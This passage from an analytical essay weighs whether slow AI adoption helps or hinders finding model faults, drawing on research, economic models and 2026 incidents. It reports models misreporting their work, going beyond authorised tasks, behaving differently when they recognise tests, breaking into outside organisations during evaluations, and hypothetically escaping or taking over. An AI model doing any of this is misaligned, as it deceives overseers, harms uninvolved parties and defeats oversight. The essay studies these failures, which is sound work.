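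In his reply, Mowshowitz argued that progress had already jumped several times, naming GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible cases. He expects the most dangerous jumps to come when greater capability makes safety methods stop working and, at the same time, makes failures more harmful. He thinks a developer that waits for visible damage before reacting to exponential progress will always react too late.

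His list is based on impressions and DeepMind's evidence on averages across many tasks. Both could be right, because average scores can rise smoothly while a new product lets people give models a new kind of work. That new work matters more for iterative deployment, because exposure to it starts near zero and lessons from earlier models apply least.

### Failures that trial and error misses

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what breaks and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argues that humanity will probably be fine if this method works for AI, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. Two of these cases were already well known. AI capabilities might leap so suddenly that a design has to be right the first time, and a model might behave well to deceive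 its overseers. Most of the essay covers more ordinary cases.

In one scenario, somebody asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. It works, and the plans spread around the world. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and no test of the generator would prompt anyone to. Another case is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did its damage slowly. Only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the problem.

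Wentworth also borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. A campaigner can learn by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, a developer can learn from millions of ratings which answers people like without learning which ones helped them.

Faster adoption would not solve any of these problems. It would spread the generator's plans sooner. Leaded petrol was already very widely used, but people lacked time. More ratings from Bob would only make the campaigner more persuasive.

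Wentworth anticipates the objection that humanity has survived even though large organisations hide problems all the time, and answers that twentieth-century technology was too weak to wipe people out. A better objection is that trial and error works better on some problems than others, because some give quicker and clearer feedback. Researchers can often restate a hard problem so that they can learn about it from small experiments. Developers can also raise the stakes gradually, for instance by letting an agent pay small bills before large ones. The first attempt at something truly dangerous may still have to succeed, but people can learn a great deal beforehand.

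That reply is convincing for the models now in use, because people have survived and corrected nearly all the failures seen so far. It is weaker if a model behaves differently once the stakes are high. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), an essay prompted partly by Wentworth's, considers whether people could start with a fairly powerful AI that is mostly under control and carefully work towards one that fully accepts correction. Its author calls the attempt to answer this question "somewhat rambling and unsatisfying", and believes that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and probably fail.

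### Removing the sign and leaving the cause

Wentworth's most specific complaint is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the well-rated ones. He believes that this removes faults that raters notice and favours faults that they overlook, even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone. As an analogy, he imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting its errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have the same trouble as before.

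Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails in 1% of tasks and people notice half of the failures. Training then removes 90% of the kind people notice and 10% of the rest.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures people notice | 0.50% of tasks | 0.05% |
| Failures people miss | 0.50% | 0.45% |
| All failures | 1.00% | 0.50% |

The developer sees a tenfold improvement, but the real improvement is twofold. After the fix, the developer also needs ten times as many tasks to see one failure, so slow adoption hinders learning more than it did before.

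Models that recognise tests make this worse, because training against bad test results may teach a model to behave well only in tests. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of what another copy of the model had done, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one. But in tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own goals, GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it suspected an alignment test in 27% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use.

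Some failures remain visible even when developers train models on human feedback. ChatGPT's flattery, the calculator trick and the sandbox escape all came to light in the past two years, while developers relied heavily on such training. That is evidence against the strongest version of Wentworth's argument, though nobody can count the failures that went unseen. The flattery also partly supports him, since users' approval helped cause it, through training, and then helped hide it.

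Developers can also look for the cause of a failure, as OpenAI eventually did with the goblins, instead of penalising its symptoms. They can hold some known cases out of training to check whether a fix generalises. If training on half of the cases also corrects the other half, it has probably changed more than the model's behaviour on the trained examples. But a model that recognises tests might pass both halves, so the held-back cases need to look like real use.

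Another precaution is to avoid training on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's draft guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe include this precaution, according to Mowshowitz's September 2026 summary. If developers punished bad intentions in the chain of thought, a model might learn to stop writing them down. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may learn to obscure their intent anyway, which would make deception much harder for their graders to detect.

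Both sides may be right about the same model, since training can remove most of a problem's cause but not all of it. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the remainder could do.

### Do known failures become rarer?

Williams and colleagues published rates for nine kinds of disallowed content in real ChatGPT use. The table gives six of them, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Kind of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
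|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

If lessons simply accumulated, the numbers would fall from left to right in every row. They do so only in the last two, and self-harm barely changes. Of all nine kinds of failure, six were more common in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-5. Every rate is below 1 in 1,000, the labels do not show how serious each case was, and users' requests may have changed. The company may also have accepted more borderline answers in return for fewer needless refusals. Still, slow adoption cannot explain why these failures came back, since they are among the most familiar failures of chatbots and hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT.

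Williams and colleagues also found that the rates of most misbehaviours varied more during one model's deployment than between models, but the most changeable ones varied more from one model to the next. Most of what a developer knows about ordinary failure rates may therefore carry over to the next model, but a few rates jump, and the developer cannot tell in advance which ones.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

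Replaying recorded conversations with an unreleased model can reveal those jumps before customers encounter them. OpenAI researchers described an early version in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations". The later study by Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction in 12. In the other case, it predicted that sexual content would become less common with GPT-5.2, but it became two-thirds more common.

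OpenAI's older tests, built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted the direction in only 7 of the 13 cases, about the same as chance. This is a problem for the idea that developers can carry lessons over by turning failures into tests. Difficult prompts can show whether people can still provoke an old failure, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter it. OpenAI had more success with tests built from its long-running model's failures, although it did not publish before-and-after rates.

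Replay also mostly avoids the problem of models recognising tests. The copy of GPT-5.2 that judged the records labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

Replay is limited because it tests a new model on the ways people used earlier ones. The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and every conversation with an attached file, so it contained little of the deep integration that companies are slowly building. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested replay on shallow material, using about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 and five newer OpenAI models. In about two-thirds of these conversations the user had written no more than two messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

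Even so, the average forecast was usable, and the old conversations elicited GPT-5.1's calculator trick at roughly its real rate, although people wrote them before the trick existed. But for six kinds of failure in agents' work, such as lying about the use of tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme misses probably explain that multiple, because the average error across all the misalignment categories, including these six, was only 3.6-fold by another calculation. Larger errors on these six are still what one would expect, because the old conversations contain hardly any agent work.

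When adoption is slow, customers therefore reveal fewer failures in the current model and leave fewer records for testing the next one. Suppose a new model mishandles one payroll job in 500, and the developer can replay every payroll job that customers gave the old model. With 100 such jobs, there is an 18% chance that the fault appears at least once. With 1,000 jobs, the chance is 86%. A developer could write artificial payroll jobs, but they would contain only the complications that its staff had thought of. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

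### The model that got worse

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when doing so might be unsafe.

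Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model gave up on tasks less often. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. If that is the cause, correcting the tendency to give up too early may have made the model worse at staying within its permissions. OpenAI said it would investigate.

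Two months earlier, OpenAI had described much the same overreach in its long-running model, along with its remedies. The lesson carried over to later testing but not to the model's behaviour. OpenAI checked whether GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its authority, found that it did not, and withheld it. Customers can have had little influence on either result, because GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for only 25 days. The press reports contain no test scores, so it is impossible to tell how large the regression was or how close OpenAI came to releasing the model anyway.

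Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. By Wentworth's argument, OpenAI should look for the cause, but rewarding honest-looking reports is risky because it could make a model either more honest or merely better at satisfying the checks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, evidently having decided that this model was good enough, but the release does not show whether the company found the cause.

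### Models that go on learning after release

The discussion so far assumes that a model stays the same between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) examines continual learning, in which a model's internal numbers keep changing as people use it. A chatbot that remembers a user's name, by contrast, only looks up stored text. In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that continual learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models and was probably some way off. But companies have strong reasons to want it. For example, a coding assistant that learned from corrections would stop repeating the same mistakes.

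It would also shorten the feedback loop, because a correction could take effect the same day instead of at the next release. But the model people use would no longer be the model people tested. Suppose users often object when the assistant refuses a request, and most have legitimate reasons. An assistant that learns from their satisfaction will gradually refuse less, although nobody attacked it or decided to change it. OpenAI's flattering update came from a similar pressure, but it was a distinct version that the company could withdraw. New learning can also overwrite old learning, including the model's safety training.

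A slow adopter, such as a bank that began using a continually learning model six months after its release, would get a version that early users had shaped and evaluators had never examined. The early users' record of safe use would partly describe a different model. If something went wrong, investigators would have to work out whether the original training or the later learning was the cause.

The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before retesting, keeping detailed logs of what it learns, and separating the parts that hold its safety training from the parts that change. It considers none of these ideas fully developed. A model that learns from everything it encounters would also learn from constant testing, and might become better at passing the tests without becoming safer.

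## Whether slow adoption costs safety or buys it

Slow adoption leaves developers with less evidence about a model, but it also limits the damage a fault can do before anyone finds it. If only 50 companies let an agent run their payroll, a fault that pays salaries into the wrong accounts can hurt at most those 50. Some researchers therefore see slow adoption as a safeguard, while others see it as a delay in learning what is wrong.

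### Slow diffusion as a safeguard

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because new methods have to become products, people and firms have to decide to use them, and organisations and laws have to adjust. Each stage takes time, so a sudden advance in a laboratory doesn't bring an equally sudden change outside it. They think that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that the slow later stages give society many chances to intervene.

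"AI as Normal Technology" finds that adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. An earlier paper, "Against Predictive Optimization", lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, largely because developers cannot test a complex model under every condition in which it will be used. Generative AI is used more widely, but for little of people's work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

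Their own examples also show that use can reveal problems that testing misses. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on doctors who had spotted the sepsis themselves. Slower adoption would have exposed fewer patients to the tool, but the error came to light because hospitals used it. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently had not expected people to have.

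Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feedback loop in which use improves products and better products attract more use. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how much each improved version could drive, and so how much data it could collect. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that AI has finished learning from the internet and "now AI needs to learn by doing". If that is right, slow adoption holds back capability too, so models cannot get far ahead of people's experience with them.

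This applies more to self-driving cars than to frontier models. Developers can improve a model's coding or mathematics on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and can learn from how their own staff use the model. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were accelerating in 2026 while its strongest models remained unreleased.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that their argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down, because the limits lie outside the technology. They distinguished deployment from diffusion, noting that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. They conceded that the effects of chatbots on some users' mental health had surprised most observers, and concluded that institutions should prepare to react quickly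 to harms they cannot predict. In a footnote, they accepted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI systems became able to improve themselves.

The events of 2026 count against part of the argument that slow adoption makes AI safer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and breached the Australian Medicare portal during training and evaluation, before any customer had adopted the models involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent internet access is a kind of deployment, but caution by customers such as hospitals does not slow that kind of deployment.

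The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption so far is consistent with either decades of slow adoption or a sudden rush in a few years.

### Time to prepare for misuse

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at CSET, gives a different reason to value delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she points out that it costs more and more to train the most capable model, but less and less to match any given level of capability. A capability that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She therefore doubts that governments can keep a dangerous ability away from terrorists indefinitely. But they can use the time between its first appearance in a frontier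 model and its wide availability to adapt. She calls this period an adaptation buffer.

During this buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner, writing as a non-expert, suggests that governments could help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of dangerous capabilities or forecasting them earlier.

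The length of an adaptation buffer depends on how fast capability spreads to attackers, so it differs from an adoption lag. A bank that takes two years to approve an AI system does not slow attackers down. Slow adoption can even waste the buffer, since some defences, such as software that uses the best models to find security holes, work only if companies install them. Other defences, such as stockpiling masks, don't require anyone to adopt AI.

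Toner thought in April 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If she was right about when it began and that it would last a couple of years, most of it has passed. She warned that buffers might be too short if AI advances very quickly, and she did not claim that the approach would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Four economic models

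Economists have tried to calculate how fast society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, consider an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new one improves faster, but it may lead to a disaster, after which it does damage in every sector that uses it. Some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Society starts with a probability *µ₀* that a disaster is coming and becomes more optimistic with every quiet year:

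*µ(t) = µ₀e^(−λt) / (µ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − µ₀)*

Here *t* is the number of years without a disaster, and *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. In their example *µ₀* is 20% and *λ* is 0.05 a year, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected damage from being stuck with a harmful technology. The least vulnerable sectors therefore switch first, and adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. In the example, half of the sectors could not switch back, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows with capability, while a short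 delay sacrifices little compared with the large gains still to come. Private firms adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage.

These results depend on the assumption that society learns about the danger only through the passage of time. The formula for *µ(t)* contains no term for adoption, so society would learn just as much if nobody used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption may help people learn in practice.

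Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people can learn about AI's harms only by using it. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* for each unit of adoption, but with probability *µ* it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of adoption, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1. Full adoption therefore reveals with certainty whether AI is harmful.

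Suppose first that society can abandon AI when it proves harmful. Full adoption is then worth *b* − *µd* in the first period. In the second it is worth *b* if AI has proved harmless, which has probability 1 − *µ*, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor *δ* for the later period, adopting at once pays if:

*µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)*

Gans's payoffs imply a plus sign in the denominator, although his manuscript prints a minus sign. With invented values of *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9 and no prospect of learning, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. The prospect of learning raises this limit to about 39%. At 35%, full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period but gains 0.585 in the second, because society continues only if AI is harmless.

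If society cannot undo adoption, whatever it adopts in the first period stays in use in the second. The table applies Gans's payoffs to the same values.

| Probability that AI is harmful | Best early adoption without learning | With learning, if reversible | With learning, if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | None | 100% | 47% |
| 35% | None | 100% | None |

When adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimist more cautious and a mild pessimist bolder. Both adopt partially, which provides evidence while limiting how much they cannot undo.

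Gans also considers harms that a laboratory can discover without public use, where there is no reason to speed up adoption for the sake of learning. He thinks laboratory tests work well where the tested process stays the same in the real world, as with building codes, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI. He adds that preparing for harm can partly replace learning from use, because discovering a harm early is worth less if society has already reduced the damage AI could do. This gives people who favour resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, a further reason not to hurry.

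Both models assume that everyone sees the same evidence. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) instead assumes that a developer learns privately as it scales up an irreversible technology, and that the regulator does not know what the developer may discover or how. The policy that does best in the worst case is a fixed fee plus a hard limit. Below the limit the developer pays nothing extra for continuing, so it has every reason to stop if it finds bad news. The limit should move only when the regulator learns more.

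The limit protects against "weak optimism," in which a developer is just confident enough to continue although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. If a technology's harms are rare and extreme, each month without a disaster may create this optimism. Slow adoption can produce a record without disasters. A few thousand payroll jobs without a serious failure may reassure a developer that stands to profit, but they give an outsider little evidence about safety.

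*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the same two economists, assumes that people learn both by scaling up a technology and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. The best worst-case policy is now a limit on how much the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. It is the only such policy that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Slow adoption can also give people time to make a harmful technology safer.

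In this model, a developer that chooses to stay below the speed limit never makes society worse off than the regulator's own plan would. The developer holds back because it knows more than the regulator and sees value in waiting for more information. A company that delays using an agent because its lawyers are busy, or because it expects a better model next year, has no such private knowledge about safety, so the result doesn't show that its delay is harmless.

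| Model | How people learn of the danger | Can society undo adoption? | Can capability rise while adoption lags? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time alone | Only in some sectors | Yes | Adopt slowly, then faster |
| Gans | Use, or laboratory tests | Yes in one version, no in the other | No, capability is fixed | With learning from use, adopt at once if reversible and the risk is not too high |
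| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024 | Scaling up, which the developer observes privately | No | No | A hard limit |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026 | Scaling up and time | No | No | A limit on speed |

Koh and Sanguanmoo use a single number for how far a technology has advanced, which can stand for development or deployment. Their models therefore cannot represent a frontier AI system that hardly anyone uses. Acemoglu and Lensman let development and deployment advance separately, but in their model slow adoption cannot reduce learning. None of these models combines rising capability, lagging adoption and learning that depends on use, which is the combination that matters for iterative deployment. They also don't include a series of AI systems that may each bring a new fault.

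### A fault that passes between two models

A small example can partly show how the harm from early use combines with the chance to learn from it. A developer releases one model and later a stronger one, and both contain the same hidden fault. Let *a* be the adoption of the first model, measured as the expected number of times the fault appears within the feedback window. The chance of seeing it at least once is then 1 − *e*^(−*a*), which is 39% when *a* is 0.5 and 63% when *a* is 1. Each appearance does harm *c*, so early use does expected harm *c* × *a*. If nobody sees the fault in time, it does harm *C* in the stronger model.

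*expected cost = c × a + C × e^(−a)*

Raising *a* from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5*c* of early harm and reduces the chance of missing the fault from 60.7% to 36.8%. This lowers total expected harm only if 0.239*C* is greater than 0.5*c*, that is, if *C* exceeds about 2.1*c*. If *C* is 5*c*, expected harm falls from 3.5*c* to 2.8*c*, but if *C* is only 1.5*c*, it rises from 1.4*c* to 1.6*c*. Expected harm is lowest when *a* equals the natural logarithm of *C*/*c*, so even if *C* is ten times *c*, raising *a* above about 2.3 increases expected harm.

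This calculation leaves out the benefits of using AI. It also assumes that the developer fixes any fault it sees, that people adopt the second model to the same extent either way, and that early harm ends with the first model. The threshold rises when any of these assumptions fails.

| Change to the example | Faster adoption pays if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1*c* |
| The developer fixes only half of the faults it sees | 4.2*c* |
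| Faster early adoption also raises later adoption, and the cost of an unseen fault, by 20% | 3.0*c* |
| Early harm is irreversible and costs as much again in each of nine later generations | 21*c* |
| Seeing the fault already does half of the later damage | 4.2*c* |
| Seeing the fault already does all of the later damage | It never pays |

Irreversible harm raises the threshold in two ways. If an agent leaks medical records, patients may suffer the consequences for years after the developer has corrected the model, so each unit of early use does more harm. In the last row, which is more extreme, the fault appears only when it causes a catastrophe, so seeing it early doesn't prevent the damage. The total is *C* + *c* × *a*, which more adoption can only increase. This is David Robinson's worry about trial and error.

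A fault often does far less harm early on than it could in a stronger model, because agents tend to get more access and less supervision over time. For faults like this, *C* could easily be ten or a hundred times *c*, and the case for early use holds under most of the changes in the table.

### Slow first and fast later

Assuming that later adoption stays the same leaves out the most important difference between the two positions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to remain slow in high-stakes work, which would limit the harm from the stronger model too. To include this, let *C* be the harm from an unseen fault when later adoption is 1, and suppose that this harm rises in proportion to later adoption.

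| Adoption of the first model | Adoption of the second | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5*c* + 0.30*C* |
| 1 | 1 | *c* + 0.37*C* |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5*c* + 0.61*C* |
| 1 | 0.5 | *c* + 0.18*C* |

Expected harm is lower when adoption is slow both times than when it is twice as fast both times. The developer misses the fault more often, but fewer people suffer from it. Much heavier use can reverse this. With adoption of 3 both times, the expected harm is 3*c* + 0.15*C*, which is lower than in the first row if *C* exceeds about 16*c*. The worst pattern in the table for any serious fault is slow adoption followed by fast adoption, because the developer learns little from the first model before many people rely on the second.

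Acemoglu and Lensman recommend this pattern of a slow start followed by acceleration. In their model it is right because the quiet early years provide evidence whether or not anyone uses the technology. If the evidence has to come from use, a quiet early period may mean only that few people were using it.

ChatGPT users adopted reasoning models slowly at first, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose automatically when to use one. OpenAI at least had hundreds of millions of users and could withdraw a bad version within days. Companies could produce a similar jump in riskier work if they only pilot today's agents and then fully deploy the next generation, as in Tewari's model.

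Slow adoption offers more protection in some fields than in others. Hospitals will probably remain slow to adopt AI, because regulators, insurers and professional rules limit what doctors may delegate to any model, old or new. Programmers already use agents heavily enough to expose many faults early. The danger is greatest in work such as payroll, purchasing and insurance claims, where agents have had little real use and few outside rules would stop a company from suddenly giving a new model much more to do.

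## What internal use and limited release can teach instead

A developer that cannot count on customers to try a new ability in time can still learn from its own staff and chosen partners, who often get a model months before the public. Nobody else can give feedback during those months. What the developer can learn from these two groups depends on how long their early access lasts and how closely their work resembles what the public will do later.

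### How long the public has waited

Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest dates for internal use and limited release. Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Anthropic then opened it to selected partners, but not to ordinary customers. Accounts differ on when the wait ended. The post, written four months after internal use began, describes Mythos as still unreleased. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of the company. On either account, the public waited at least twice as long as the roughly seven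 weeks that a model typically remains the most capable.

The gap had reopened by October. According to The Indian Express, staff polled about the strongest of Anthropic's three unreleased models reported about twice the productivity gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, though METR gave the polls little weight. Such polls measure how useful people find a model, not how safely it behaves.

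On 30 November, Amodei announced a pause in general releases. The reason was that Anthropic's safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model. Anthropic continued to sell new versions, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The newsletter Tech Trenches describes the hold as covering some newer models until Anthropic has better classifiers for detecting misuse. It objects that outsiders cannot audit the delays, because Anthropic sets the dates and decides when its safety work is good enough.

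### What staff and partners can find

Internal use is much easier to monitor than public use. A developer can read a whole session, ask the employee what they wanted, and withdraw the model within hours without disrupting any customer's business. OpenAI did most of this with its long-running model.

Staff also use models very heavily. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. The figure is offhand, but such heavy use should reveal some failures of long runs and large teams of agents before customers encounter them.

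Internal use and limited release expose a model mainly to a few kinds of work. Suppose a developer's 2,000 employees each give a new model ten coding jobs every working day, while its finance team and each of its 50 partners give it 30 payroll jobs a week. A 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 50,000 jobs requires about 150,000 jobs, which would take about eight working days for coding and nearly two years for payroll.

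| Who uses the model | Jobs a week | Time to reach 150,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, for coding | 100,000 | A week and a half |
| The finance team, for payroll | 30 | About 96 years |
| Fifty partners, for payroll | 1,500 | About two years |

During a four-month head start like the one for Mythos, the partners would have about a 40% chance of seeing the payroll fault. If a more common fault affected 1 job in 1,000, they would probably see it within two weeks. The partners also have 50 different sets of databases and approval rules, and the developer can require them by contract to log what happened after each job.

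The AI Futures Project guesses that limited release to partners misses most of the benefits of public release. Many of those benefits, such as public awareness of what models can do, have little to do with finding faults. But a developer could learn more about faults in one kind of deep integration from 50 well-chosen companies that report their mistakes than from ten million people who use the model for homework.

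Staff and limited-release partners differ from members of the public such as worried parents or 15-year-olds. Staff know how models fail and often want them to succeed, and partners are usually organisations with lawyers and security teams. Harms that develop only over months of private conversation would be unlikely to appear in either group.

The public also can't complain about a model that hasn't been released, so the developer's own account carries more weight than it should. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to judge how far AI was automating its research. In a review that May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It recommended a larger sample and finer answer options, and thought Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.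 Few people outside the company could have found the mistake without this review, which Anthropic had invited.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

Several of the most serious failures of 2026 happened in laboratories' own tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases at four developers.

| Developer | What its models did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
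| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, and the company disclosed the result on 30 July |
| Meta | Broke into another company | Meta said in August that a misconfigured security test had let the model reach the internet |
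| Google | Broke into three companies in May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal |

These warnings did not depend on customers, so slow adoption cannot have delayed them. The same warnings might have taken much longer to emerge from customer use, since few companies give agents so much freedom. Developers also acted on what they learned. In August, OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions for its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

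But learning this harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part. The usual argument for learning inside the company is that mistakes there stay small and reversible, which is true only if the test environment really is closed.

The developers were also slow to notice. Like the Medicare breach, Anthropic's three break-ins were discovered only when staff searched old runs. If each break-in happened in a single run, the rate was about 1 in 47,000, and a reviewer who read one run in every hundred would have had a 3% chance of seeing at least one of them. The models had done enough tasks to reveal the problem, but nobody had checked the runs closely enough.

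There may be many more cases. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but if it is even roughly right, the public has heard about only a small part of what internal testing revealed.

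The four cases in the table came from tests of hacking ability, in which a model is told to attack something, so they are weaker evidence about everyday work such as running payroll. The Medicare breach is more worrying in this respect because OpenAI had only asked that model to research spending on medicines.

### The argument against holding models back

Most safety checks come between internal use and public release, which the AI Futures Project thinks is often too late. In its simplified account, a company uses a model internally to help build a stronger successor, then releases the successor. If the successor can't or won't seize power, the company uses it internally to build the next one. A takeover would happen after release, but the goals behind it would have formed earlier, while AI systems inside the company were doing the research.

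A check before release could fail in several ways by then. A model capable of taking over might behave well during tests, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or escape. Someone might steal it. Companies and governments would also want to use such a powerful model before their rivals did.

Delaying public release also has drawbacks. Society would form its opinions and rules around models that are months out of date, and only a few people would have access to the strongest ones. Outside researchers would have worse tools for safety work. The author therefore recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, the author goes further and suggests that companies release each one publicly before using it for their own research.

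Misuse is the most obvious objection. The author concedes that holding back the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces the short-term danger. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because release also shows defenders what they face and lets more of them prepare. A developer could try to keep its public models permanently behind its internal ones so that defenders always had the advantage. The author thinks this would be expensive and hard to sustain, and that society would be less prepared for any later jump in the public models.

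Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer supports the short-term concession, at least where defenders use the time. Anthropic gave misuse as the reason for its November hold, and misuse is where the author's case is weakest. The hold also partly meets the author's condition, because the company postponed internal use of one model and the training of another.

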